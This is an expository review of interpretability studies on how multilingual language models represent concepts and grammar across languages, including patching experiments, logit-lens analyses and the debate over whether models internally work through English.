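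To find out, they compared the first sentences of English and French versions of a paragraph, and then the last sentences. First and last sentences are equally long on average, so stray activations should affect both equally, but the last sentences overlapped more. When the researchers paired unrelated paragraphs instead, the last sentences overlapped less than the first ones. With more context, the model apparently represents translations more similarly and unrelated texts more differently, which supports the second explanation. Jermyn and Gurnee ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. Even so, overlap figures for single sentences are not comparable with those for whole paragraphs.

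### A concept averaged over five languages

Shared features could still be a side effect, and the model could instead rely on concepts tied to particular languages. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility with patching. They mainly used Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and prompts that gave five example translations followed by a word to translate.

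In their first experiment, one prompt asked for a German word, such as the one for "book", in Italian. The other asked for a French word, such as the one for "lemon", in Chinese. The researchers copied the state of the last token from the German–Italian run into the French–Chinese run, one layer at a time. The result depended on the layer:

- up to layer 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon";
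- from layer 12 to about layer 16, it gave the Italian word for "lemon";
- in later layers, it gave the Italian word for "book".

At the last token, the model determines the output language before information about the concept arrives, and for a few layers an experimenter can change the language without changing the concept.

Two accounts fit this pattern. The model may represent concept and language independently, so that a single French output stage, for example, can express a concept from any source language. Or it may have a separate version of each concept for each language, such as a "French lemon" and a "German lemon", with a translation circuit for each pair of languages. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues ran five prompts for translating "book" from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They averaged the states at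 the last token of the word being translated across the five prompts, then inserted the average at the corresponding place in the French–Chinese prompt, from a chosen layer onwards.

Suppose that concept and language are independent, so that the state for a word is a sum c + l, where c encodes the concept and l the language. The average over five languages is then

c + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅) / 5

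If the languages share a common concept representation c, averaging across them preserves it and blends only the language part. If each language has its own version of the concept, the average is a mixture that no French–Chinese translation circuit has learned to process, so the probability of the correct Chinese word should fall.

When the researchers patched in a state averaged across language pairs, starting at any layer up to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" with high probability. The average worked better than a state from a single pair. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair brought no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages and not merely from averaging out noise. The researchers found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual. When the researchers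 inserted the averaged states into a prompt that asked for a definition, the model wrote definitions about as good as those it gave for the word itself, or slightly better.

This is strong evidence against language-bound concepts, at least for the concepts tested. These were mostly things one can draw, such as books and lemons, for which most languages have a close equivalent. Dumas and colleagues did not test words that lack one, such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. The result also doesn't rule out English as a pivot, because a concept stored in an English-like form would survive the averaging even though English was not among the languages averaged.

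### What the averaging improves

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the experiment on 26 training snapshots of the European model EuroLLM-1.7B. They used 398 concepts, all nouns, and required the whole output word to be correct, whereas Dumas and colleagues had measured only the probability of its first token.

States averaged over many language pairs matched or outperformed the unpatched model for most target languages, even early in training. For Chinese and Russian output, they matched or outperformed states from an English prompt, even though English made up half the training data for most of the run. If the model had first built concepts for English and only later generalised them, the English states should have had an advantage early on. Körner and colleagues conclude that language-specific concept spaces do not form much earlier than the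 shared one.

They also read the outputs, with native speakers labelling the errors, and found that some of the improvement came from resolving ambiguous words and copying less, rather than from better translation. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The unpatched model sometimes chose "avocado", while the averaged state produced "attorney", the answer in the key. Few languages use one word for both, so averaging leaves only the sense the languages share. Averaging also stopped the model from copying words that look the same in both languages. For example, the unpatched model left French *tour* as "tour", while the patched model translated it as "tower".

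These cases weaken the claim that averaging makes the model a better translator, but not the case for language-neutral concepts, which needs only that the average remain usable. If the languages share a space of meanings, the average should keep the sense common to several languages and drop the one peculiar to French. For the rarest words, however, patching from other languages into French–English and Spanish–English prompts made the translation worse, which suggests that the model aligns uncommon concepts poorly.

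### Separating content from language

A successful patch can also mislead because a state copied from a French run may improve the answer by carrying either the content of the sentence or a general signal such as "translate into English". To separate the two, Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, chose sentences that a model translated well between one pair of languages and badly between another. They copied the last token's state from the good run into the bad one. As controls, they instead copied the state from a different sentence that the model had also translated well, or the average state over many such sentences.

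In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patching in a state from another run at layer 16 switched the output to English whichever sentence the state came from, so the signal carried no content. One layer later, states from the matching sentence began to produce better output than states from a different sentence. When both runs were translating into the same language, output with the matching state scored 4.4 points higher than output with a mismatched one, on a 100-point scale of similarity to a human translation. The gain was small, but the mismatched state made the output worse than no patch at all, as expected if the state carries content. In a third stage, at about layer 24, the model selected a particular language other than English. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B went through the same stages in the same order.

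This finding may be compatible with that of Dumas and colleagues, who found that the language came before the concept. They switched the language to Italian, and in Gemma the widely used languages in Latin script behaved like English, taking effect at layers 15 to 17. The late stage mainly concerns languages in other scripts and pairs of close relatives such as Norwegian and Swedish. A model might therefore select a broad kind of output early and the exact language late.

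Qian and Scherrer ran a similar test on reading comprehension. When they copied the state from a language in which the model answered correctly, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With states from other questions, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. The answers were the letters A to D in every language, so the state may have carried only the chosen letter, which weakens the evidence for language-neutral concepts.

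### Language entropy

All these models were trained on whatever mixture of languages their developers chose, but *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* controlled the mixture. Its researchers trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters, similar in design to GPT-2, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, depending on the model, and the other four languages split the rest equally. One more model was trained only on the other four languages. The tokenizers were trained on equal amounts of text in all five languages, so that differences between models would reflect the training data.

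The researchers then fitted each model with a cross-layer transcoder, the tool that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude, and scored every feature for language entropy. They took a balanced sample of short sequences and counted the sequences in each language, A₁ to A₅, in which the feature was active. The share belonging to language i is

pᵢ = Aᵢ / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

and the language entropy is

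H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

where dividing by log 5, the largest possible value, puts the score between 0 and 1. A feature active only in Arabic scores 0. One that is equally active in French and German and silent elsewhere scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five languages scores 1. To get a figure for a whole layer, the researchers averaged its features, giving more weight to those that were active more often.

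Entropy was fairly low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. This pattern appeared at every proportion of English, and also in the existing model Llama-3.2-1B. In the model without English, entropy peaked at layers 5 and 6. In smaller, four-layer models trained on simple stories, entropy was similar across all layers. A network may need a certain depth before it can have separate layers for processing input, for shared processing and for producing output.

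The model trained without English matters most here because it shows that features can become multilingual without a dominant language. The researchers call the shared space a fundamental property of the architecture, which is a strong claim to base on one type of small model and five languages that all have plenty of text. The overlap between English features and those of other languages also depended somewhat on the training mixture, rising from 77% to 84% as the share of English grew.

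High entropy doesn't show that a feature stands for a concept. A feature for commas, or for the beginning of a sentence, could be active equally often in every language and would score close to 1. The overlap measure deals with this problem by comparing translations with unrelated texts, but entropy is calculated without regard to what the texts mean. The researchers partly addressed this limitation by tracing circuits for particular prompts. When the model completed a sentence such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the middle layers contained groups of features that were active across the languages. Circuits for determiners, such as "the" and "a", remained largely language-specific.

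### How the model selects the output language

In these models, a small set of features in the last layers is largely responsible for putting the result into a particular language. Each is active on between half and nearly all of the tokens in its language. The tokens where it is inactive are mostly at the beginning of a text, where a few letters could belong to English, French or German. These features get their information about the language from features in the early layers and from the tokens themselves.

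The researchers tested the role of the late features by switching off those of one language and adding those of another, using activations from a translated prompt. The right word in the new language moved well up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Making it the top choice usually required changing additional features or searching for the right intervention strength, so the late features influence the choice of language but don't fully control it.

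Qian and Scherrer's results make the role of late features less certain. In Gemma, the difference between closely related output languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian, corresponded neatly to a few late features, yet editing those features at the last token did not change the output language. The edit had little chance of working, since even copying the entire state at that layer changed the language in only 6–7% of cases, compared with 0–3% with no patch. By then, information about the language may be spread over earlier tokens, which the patch did not change. For the switch to English, copying the entire state worked in 76–97% of cases, but no set of features that Qian and Scherrer tried reproduced the effect.

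These experiments suggest that language identity is present at several depths and at several tokens, not just in a single "language switch" at the end of the network. Lindsey and colleagues changed Claude's output language through features in its first few layers.

### Why performance is weaker outside English

The models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations* did better in English even when all five languages had equal amounts of training text, although shared middle layers should help every language. To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned a model separately on Arabic, Chinese and German. They then updated its transcoder to match and looked for the features that had changed most, reasoning that these would show where the original model was weak.

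The largest changes were in the last layers, where the altered features became stronger and raised the probability of words in the target language. The middle layers needed little change. The researchers examined more than 40 example circuits and found that activating groups of the altered features could help the model reach the right answer. These results suggest that the model often has the concept but expresses it too weakly in the target language.

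Tokenization causes problems in the early layers. Although the tokenizer was trained on balanced data, it broke many Arabic words into small fragments. The model had to use the layers up to layer 3 to reassemble these words, and the fragments had weaker connections to the features that mattered most for the answer.

The diagnosis fits the other findings, but fine-tuning shows where a model can most easily improve, which may not be where the original fault lay. The last layers directly determine the output, so training may change them first whatever the cause of the fault. The activation experiments are better evidence because they show that strengthening particular features helps.

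### Similar geometry without shared parts

Much of the evidence that languages share a space of concepts is that translations have nearby vectors, or vectors arranged in the same pattern. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) showed that this similarity is weak evidence by comparing models that were trained separately. They used the Goldfish models, small transformers that each have their own vocabulary and were trained on text in a single language, and compared all 36 pairs of nine languages. English made up at most 0.1% of the training text for the other eight.

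Each model represents every sentence as a vector. Zhou and colleagues collected about 5,000 translated sentences for each pair of languages, used four fifths of them to fit a mapping, and kept the rest for testing. For English and French, the rows of X are the English model's vectors and the rows of Y are the French model's vectors for the translations. They looked for the matrix W that makes XW as close as possible to Y, subject to WᵀW = I. That condition restricts W to rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances and angles between the vectors.

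After this single rotation, the nearest vector in the other model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, up from 0.2% without it. Mappings that could also stretch or bend the space did worse, at about 81%. The two models' sentence vectors therefore formed nearly the same pattern in different orientations. The researchers also compared five models with roughly a billion parameters from different research groups, using a similarity score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation. Translated sentences averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 for randomly paired sentences.

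Rotated states from one model can also influence another model's predictions. The researchers gave a German model, for example, a prompt about the capital of one country and replaced its state at the country's name with a rotated state from the English model for a different country. They counted a success if the second country's capital became more probable. Across five target languages, rotated states succeeded in 66–85% of cases, compared with 76–98% for states from the target model itself and about half for random vectors. The test is lenient because any increase counts, and the researchers chose the starting layer that gave the best results, but the margin over random vectors is still large.

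Languages describe much the same world, so models that learn to predict different languages may independently arrive at similar arrangements of concepts. A multilingual network with a completely separate module for each language could therefore, in principle, show the same similarity between translations as a network with a common core. Researchers cannot distinguish the two using measures that ignore rotation or tests that first fit a mapping between languages.

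Patching without a fitted mapping is a stricter test of whether representations are shared. When Zhou and colleagues inserted English states into another model without rotating them, the success rate fell clearly below the 50% achieved with random vectors. Dumas and colleagues successfully inserted an average of raw states from several languages without rotation, which would be very unlikely to work if each language had its own orientation. So within one multilingual model, concepts from different languages share coordinates as well as an overall pattern.

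Representing concepts in the same coordinates across languages does not prove that a model uses the same components to process them. French and Chinese could each have their own neurons that read from and write to a shared format, much as two programs can use the same file type.

### Features that are active but not interchangeable

Bogdanov and Huang tested whether features active in two languages had the same function in both. They took each shared feature's value from a run in one language, put it into a run of the same maths problem in the other, and measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed. If the feature means the same thing in both languages, the swap should change the prediction little.

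To test whether more similar features were also more interchangeable, they compared their ordinary autoencoders with ones trained to give a problem similar features in every language. The second kind produced geometrically more similar features at nearly every layer in all five models. In the two Qwen models, it also made swapping features between languages less disruptive at every layer tested. In Gemma, it made swaps more disruptive at all 16 layers. Llama had the largest gain in similarity of any model, but swaps became less disruptive at only 7 of its 17 layers. Greater similarity therefore did not reliably predict whether one language's features could replace another's.

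A feature can also be active in every language but have little effect in any of them. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B for features that lead the model to start translating when asked to. They tested four combinations of source, target and instruction languages, including one without English. In each model, 22 features appeared in all four settings.

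The researchers then doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero, and scored the translations. A feature that starts translation should improve the translations when doubled and harm them when set to zero. Only one feature in each model did both consistently. In Gemma 2, doubling it raised the score by 1.0 to 7.5 points, on a scale of about 100, in all 23 language combinations tested, and setting it to zero lowered the score in all of them. Its counterpart in Gemma 3 had the same effects in all but one combination, translation from Arabic to English with an Arabic instruction. This is some of the clearest evidence for a language-neutral component, because the feature has the same effect across languages.

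The other 21 features in each model failed the test, but Gemma 3 clearly depends on at least one of them to translate well. Ablating that feature lowered the score by 10 to 20 points in all four original settings, far more than ablating the feature that passed. It failed because doubling it also made translations worse, so its function cannot be simply to start a translation.

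## Whether models work through English internally

The evidence for a shared core does not settle whether models use English as a pivot. Researchers have tried to answer this by reading words from the middle layers. When a model trained mostly on English translates from French to Chinese, these words are in English, but researchers disagree about what this means.

### Reading words from the middle layers

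The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies a model's final output step to an intermediate layer. Let h be a token's vector in the residual stream after some layer, and let W_U be the matrix that the model uses at the end to score its vocabulary. Then

p = softmax(W_U · h)

gives a probability for every token, as if the model had stopped at that layer. (In practice, the model's final normalisation step rescales h first.) W_U has one row per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with h. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.

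This last step magnifies small differences in score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "flower" scores 12 and its Chinese equivalent, 花, scores 9. Softmax makes the English word about 20 times (e³) as probable, even though h points towards both words. A strong English reading can therefore come from a state that favours English only slightly.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as *fleur*, for the model to translate. Other prompts asked the model to repeat a word or to supply one that fitted a description. The researchers chose words that were a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could directly compare the probabilities of the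 Chinese and English versions.

When the largest model, with 80 layers, translated into Chinese, it went through three phases:

- In layers 1–40, the probabilities were almost uniform over the vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.
- In layers 41–70, the English word was the most probable.
- In layers 71–80, the Chinese word took over.

The same sequence appeared in the smaller models and in tests in German, French and Russian. In most languages, English came first even when the model only had to repeat a word, not translate it. Chinese was the exception, as the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the model's vocabulary is the reason. Every Chinese word they tested had its own token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

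They also measured how much of each state could affect the choice of an output token at all. Their measure, token energy, is E in

E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens t) / (average of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens s and t)

where u_t is the row of W_U for token t. A state that points in a typical token's direction scores about 1, and one perpendicular to every token scores 0. In the largest model, E stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Most of a middle-layer state therefore lies in directions that barely affect the logit lens.

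For this reason, Wendler and colleagues do not conclude that Llama 2 translates into English words and back. They propose that its middle layers work in a "concept space" that lies nearer to English tokens than to those of other languages because so much of the training data was English. On this view, English is a pivot only in the sense that the concepts are biased towards it. The result also comes from an older model with extremely imbalanced training data.

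### The case for English

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the stronger claim that models choose the main words of a sentence in a space closest to English. They prompted four models for 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb, as if it had planned the word in English.

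For Mandarin output, the share of words with an English precursor was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya-23, a model trained on 23 languages, had the lowest share, and Gemma, the least multilingual of the four, had the highest. Schut and colleagues suggest that larger models may also depend less on English, but Aya-23 has half as many parameters as Llama and a lower share.

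Their second experiment used steering vectors to change the model's output. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its text towards a topic. To steer towards "love", for example, they subtract the activation for "hate" from the activation for "love", multiply the difference by a chosen strength, and add it as the model runs. Schut and colleagues built vectors for 72 words in five languages. They counted a success when the model's sentence contained the target word and remained coherent. English vectors generally worked best, even when compared with vectors built from the language of the prompt and output.

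The researchers argue that if the concept space were fully language-neutral, vectors from every language should work about equally well. The better performance of English vectors is good evidence against perfect neutrality, and it is stronger than the logit lens results because the vectors change what the model writes. But it does not establish that the concepts are English. The researchers estimated each vector from a small set of sentences, and an English-heavy model probably represents English sentences more cleanly, so an English vector could just be a better estimate of a language-neutral concept.

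Their results are also evidence against the idea that models compose whole sentences in English and then translate them. Nouns and verbs often had English precursors, but in Llama and Aya-23 words such as articles and prepositions rarely did. A model that translated from English would presumably choose those words in English too. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also object that models sometimes perform better in other languages than in English.

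### Models trained mainly on other languages

If English words appear because English dominates the training data, changing the data should change the words. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, using models specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic. For each language, they compared a model trained mostly on English and then further trained in that language with one trained on a more balanced mixture from the start. Each model had to supply a missing word in its specialised language.

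Llama 2 again showed English in its middle layers. The models with further training showed both languages, usually with English ahead. Those trained on balanced mixtures mostly showed their specialised language from early on, with little English. Jais, the Arabic model in this group, did so even though it had trained on twice as much English as Arabic. The exception was the French model, Lucie, which sometimes gave English words higher probability than French ones, perhaps because the two languages share many spellings.

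Translation between two other languages is a better test, because the specialised language then appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the balanced Japanese model LLM-jp-3 translated French *préparation* into Chinese, the Japanese word appeared in its middle layers before the Chinese one. An earlier version of the study, *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), found that a model trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese favoured Japanese on the way to Chinese and English on the way to French. The middle layers thus seem to use a language that the model was trained on heavily and that resembles the one it is processing. English fills this role in Llama 2 because the training data contains far more English than any other language.

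The earlier study also examined how a state changes from English to Japanese in Swallow, a version of Llama 2 with further training in Japanese. For each of 30 word pairs, the researchers subtracted the state at layer 26, where the English word usually ranked first, from the state at the last layer, then averaged the differences. The average vector had only a few large dimensions, and adding it to a layer-26 state brought Japanese tokens to the top. The English and Japanese states for a concept therefore differ by roughly the same offset whatever the concept, which fits a shared concept with a separate language marker.

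English-heavy training can affect facts as well as words. Asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama 2 answered "English", while both Japanese-specialised models answered "Japanese". Asked in Japanese when the school year starts in Japan, Llama 2 correctly answered April, but its middle layers favoured September, when American schools start. Translation alone could explain an English word for April in those layers, but not a different month. September suggests that this model retrieves American facts more readily, which could happen with or without an English pivot. The evidence is limited, since the later study used only 49 questions.

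Aya-23 falls between the two extremes. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai et al., 2025) applied the logit lens to 54 translation tasks. When Aya-23-8B translated from English to Chinese, several languages, including Japanese, appeared in layers 20–27, though English remained the most probable. Llama 3.1 8B showed mainly English until the last layers, and a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese showed mainly Chinese. This example alone is weak evidence about pivots, because English was the source and Chinese the target. The comparison across all 54 tasks is more useful, and it found that Aya-23's probabilities differed significantly from Llama 3.1's for 8 of the 13 languages.

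### English as the default output

Lindsey and colleagues reached an intermediate view by tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a method that does not rely on the logit lens. They found that the multilingual features of the middle layers connect more directly to English output than to output in other languages, which makes English in this sense the default. In the circuit for the opposite of "small", for example, the multilingual features for "large" have stronger direct connections to the English word than to the French or Chinese one. The French and Chinese words depend more on additional features that promote words in a particular language.

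This arrangement would explain the logit lens results without assuming an English pivot. The lens measures how strongly a state directly promotes each output token. If language-neutral features have the strongest direct connections to English tokens, the lens will show English words until later layers add the features for another language. The explanation is untested in Llama 2, and the circuit evidence comes from a few prompts in one model.

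### Three probes on the same states

Much of this debate depends on one measuring tool. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) asked whether other tools give the same answer on the same hidden states. They used three probes on up to 12 models and 27 languages.

The first was the ordinary logit lens. The second, the tuned lens, corrects each state before decoding it:

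p = softmax(W_U · (A·h + b))

The researchers train a matrix A and a vector b for each layer so that the corrected state predicts the model's final state. This allows for the middle layers using a different format from the last layer. Wendler and colleagues avoided the method because it can erase the evidence of a detour through English. If the model's final output is Chinese, training rewards a correction that turns an English-like state into a Chinese one.

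The third probe, a Gaussian mixture, ignores the vocabulary. At each layer, the researchers collected activations from up to 100 prompts per language and fitted a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud, to each language's activations. The probability that a new state h belongs to language i is then

q_i = N(h; μ_i, S_i) / (sum over all languages j of N(h; μ_j, S_j))

where N is the height of a cloud at h, μ its centre and S its spread. A state near the middle of the French cloud and far from the others counts as French, whatever words the lenses would decode from it.

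The researchers used questions in ten non-English languages and ran the probes on states from the middle of each prompt. For the two lenses, they generated short continuations from each intermediate layer and used a separate program to identify the language of each continuation. The logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the tuned lens and the Gaussian mixture did, both of which favoured the language of the prompt. The gap between the logit lens and the Gaussian mixture was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1, especially between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers.

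Four models illustrate how much the results vary. The accuracy figures are from INCLUDE, a multilingual question-answering test, and roughly measure how multilingual each model is.

| Model | Accuracy | Decoding words or text with the logit lens | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.7% | English often keeps a high probability, even in translation between two other languages | When the top language is not the prompt's, it is sometimes English and sometimes another |
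| OLMo 2 7B | 33.8% | The top language is moderately often not the prompt's, and slightly more so as training goes on | One language clearly dominates at nearly every layer |
| Aya-23 8B | 40.1% | English is weaker than in Llama 2 | English is often the top language, but only in some layers |
| Apertus 8B | 53.1% | English is weaker still, and the target language rises earlier | When the top language is not the prompt's, it is almost never English; no language dominates until late |

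The steady decline of English from Llama 2 to Aya-23 to Apertus, a Swiss model built for many languages, supports the view that the training data matters. However, OLMo 2 did not mix languages more than Llama 2, even though it was more multilingual on the test. Its activations stay in separate regions for each language through nearly the whole network.

Bayazit and colleagues also followed OLMo 2 and Apertus through training, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens. In OLMo 2, the Gaussian mixture separated the languages clearly from the first snapshot, while the language of the decoded text became clear only over the first 20–30% of training. In Apertus, the results of both probes changed sharply between 20% and 40%. The two probes seldom gave the same top language at any stage, least of all in Apertus, so both can show little English in a model while pointing to different languages.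 The subject of the questions and the set of candidate languages had only modest effects, and instruction tuning did not consistently push the models towards English.

The study cannot determine which probe is right because nobody has a model whose internal language is known independently. Each probe also has its own bias. The logit lens favours tokens with strong direct connections to the state, and the tuned lens favours the final output. The Gaussian mixture learns to recognise the language of the input, so it can pick up a trace of that language in a state whose main content is language-neutral. Wu and Dredze found such traces in every layer of multilingual BERT that they tested. Bayazit and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so their results don't show which of these signals a model uses. All the models in their main comparisons had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

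### Answers lost on the way to the target language

Whatever form a model's middle-layer concepts take, it still has to turn them into words. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* that much of the poor output in less common languages occurs because the model solves the task in its middle layers but then fails to express the answer in the target language.

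They had Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, 108 pairs in all. With the logit lens, they checked whether any intermediate layer gave a correct translation in any language other than the source. They then calculated

translation loss proportion = (words solved at some intermediate layer − words correct in the final output) / (words wrong in the final output)

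If a model solves 80 of 100 words internally but gets only 40 right in its final output, it fails on 60. Translation accounts for 40 of those failures, or two thirds.

Translation failure accounted for more than half of the errors in 65% of language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama 3.1. From Spanish to Marathi, it accounted for 91% of Llama's errors. Aya-23 found the right concept for 85% of Spanish words on average but only 25% of Telugu words, so most of its errors when translating from Telugu came from failing to find the concept. In a smaller test on four language pairs, Llama-3.1-70B found the right concept about as often as the 8-billion-parameter model but expressed it correctly in the target language more often.

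English accounted for 31% of the correct intermediate answers in Aya-23 and 49% in Llama 3.1. Most of the rest were in other widely used languages. The mix of languages in the middle layers was similar whatever the target language, which is more consistent with a shared stage before word choice than with a strict English pivot.

The measure probably overstates how often the model had solved the task, because an answer counted if it was correct at any intermediate layer, in any of about 35 languages. The two stages are not fully separate either. Starting from Spanish, Aya-23 found the right concept 33 percentage points more often when the target was English than when it was Amharic. Bafna and colleagues tested only word translation, where finding a concept and putting it into words are easy to tell apart. In an essay or a summary, the model may have to make grammatical and factual choices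 together. The fine-tuning experiments in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* still support the general idea, because they also located the main weakness near the output.

### Written reasoning in English

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, often in English, so anyone can check whether they are "thinking in English" in this literal sense by reading the text. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports that even the most advanced models it tested often reverted to English when asked to reason in another language. Forcing them to use the user's language made the reasoning easier to follow but lowered accuracy. Further training on as few as 100 examples made the models more likely to reason in the requested language, but it still lowered accuracy.

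The language of a model's written reasoning need not match the form of its hidden computation. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models write their reasoning about maths problems in each of 11 languages, then cut it short and asked for the answer. On school-level problems, the models often answered correctly before the answer had appeared in the text. With no written reasoning, the largest model still solved about 20% of the problems on the first attempt in several widely used languages. Some of these answers were memorised. When the researchers changed one number in problems that the models had solved this way, the models still gave the old answer about 30% of the time. On competition problems, the models rarely answered correctly before the answer had appeared in the text.

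Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to track how highly each layer ranked the correct number. The ranking changed in much the same way across layers in all 11 languages, but this cannot show which language the model works through, because the answer was the same number in each. In widely used languages, the hidden states were also more similar to those for the English version of the problem. The researchers interpret this as an English-centred pathway, but a shared space would also produce this similarity.

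### Which versions survive

The claim that models translate everything into English words and back has the least support. Models often produce articles and prepositions without first representing them in English, and they can use Japanese as the intermediate language when producing Chinese. A model trained without English also developed features shared across languages. Ablating a model's English-only components during Spanish-to-French translation would test the claim more directly.

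The evidence still supports a weaker claim about English-heavy models, that their shared concepts lie closer to English than to other languages. The steering results are the best evidence for this, and the direct connections from multilingual features to English words in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest a mechanism. The strength of the bias is uncertain because the logit lens probably exaggerates it and the tuned lens may hide it. The bias also depends on training, so a figure for Llama 2 is a poor guide to a model trained on a more balanced mix of languages.

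## Grammar: when languages use the same attention heads

Grammar is a harder test than meaning of whether a model shares circuitry across languages. Nearly every language has a word for "small", so a model can use one concept of smallness in all of them. Grammatical operations differ much more between languages. Spanish verbs, for example, change form to match their subjects, while Chinese verbs do not.

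If a model organises its circuitry by operation, it should use the same attention heads for an operation in two languages that both need it. Components for an operation that only one language needs should matter only in that language. The first prediction would fail if each language had its own module, and the second would fail if the network treated all languages identically.

### One operation in English and Chinese

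*The Same but Different* tested whether languages share attention heads. It used sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, works the same way in English and Chinese. Earlier research had traced how GPT-2 solves it. Some attention heads detect the name that occurs twice, others stop later heads from attending to that name, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

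The researchers gave English and Chinese versions of the task to BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model that preferred the right name in 100% of the English sentences and 95% of the Chinese ones. In 50 sentences per language, they counted how often each head made a large contribution to the residual stream. The counts for the two languages correlated at 0.72. As a control, they compared the English counts with those from an English verb-tense task, and these correlated at 0.48. Changing the language therefore changed which heads were active less than changing the task did. Some heads seem to be active in almost any task, so only the excess over 0.48 is evidence of sharing.

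The researchers then patched heads one at a time, working backwards from the output, to identify what each one did. Nearly the same heads had the same roles in both languages.

They also compared GPT-2, trained on English, with CPM, a Chinese model of the same architecture. The two models had independently learned largely the same steps, with small differences. For instance, some heads in GPT-2 lower the scores of the names, while a head in CPM suppresses the repeated name. Since separate models can learn the same procedure, a matching procedure is weak evidence of shared parts, as is similar geometry. The result for BLOOM is stronger evidence because the same heads carry out the steps in both languages.

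### The English past tense

To test a case where the operations differ, the researchers used prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which should continue with "walked" in English, whereas the verb stays the same in Chinese. They switched to Qwen2-0.5B because BLOOM handled the Chinese version poorly.

Three heads in layer 21 promote the verb from the prompt, along with related words, in both languages. Ablating them pushed the English past-tense verbs down the model's ranking by an average of 142 places and the Chinese verbs by 202. Two heads in layer 19 promote English past-tense words such as "was" and "were". Ablating these two left the correct English verb in roughly the same place but moved its present-tense form up by an average of 83 places, so these heads apparently help by suppressing the present tense. In Chinese, ablating them moved the correct verb up by about five places.

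The clearest difference between English and Chinese came from the feed-forward networks in the last few layers. When these were ablated, the share of English prompts where the model ranked the past form above the present form fell from 97% to 47%, which is about chance. Chinese verbs have no second form to compare, so the researchers measured how often the correct verb was the model's top choice, which only fell from 25% to 24%.

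The model failed on three quarters of the Chinese prompts to begin with, which weakens the comparison. The past-tense heads also promote Chinese verbs followed by 了, which marks a completed action. The evidence fits a component that can represent past or completed action in both languages but affects the answer mainly when English requires a different verb form.

### A direction for subject number

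Subject-verb agreement involves carrying the subject's number to the verb and choosing a verb form from the right language. Languages could share only the first step. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced both steps in Gemma 2B for English and Spanish.

They patched activations between sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. In both languages, the head with the largest positive effect was head 7 in layer 13. Its output varied mainly along one direction, which separated singular subjects from plural ones. A neuron in the same layer's feed-forward network responds to this direction. It promotes plural forms such as "are" when its value is positive and singular forms such as "is" when its value is negative.

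The researchers then took the direction d from English sentences and used it to change the head's output in Spanish ones:

new output = old output ± α·d

where α sets the strength of the change. Adding d made the model predict a plural Spanish verb after a singular subject, and subtracting it made the model predict a singular verb after a plural subject. The other words near the top of the ranking mostly stayed the same. This is strong evidence for a shared procedure, because a signal from one language does the same job in the other.

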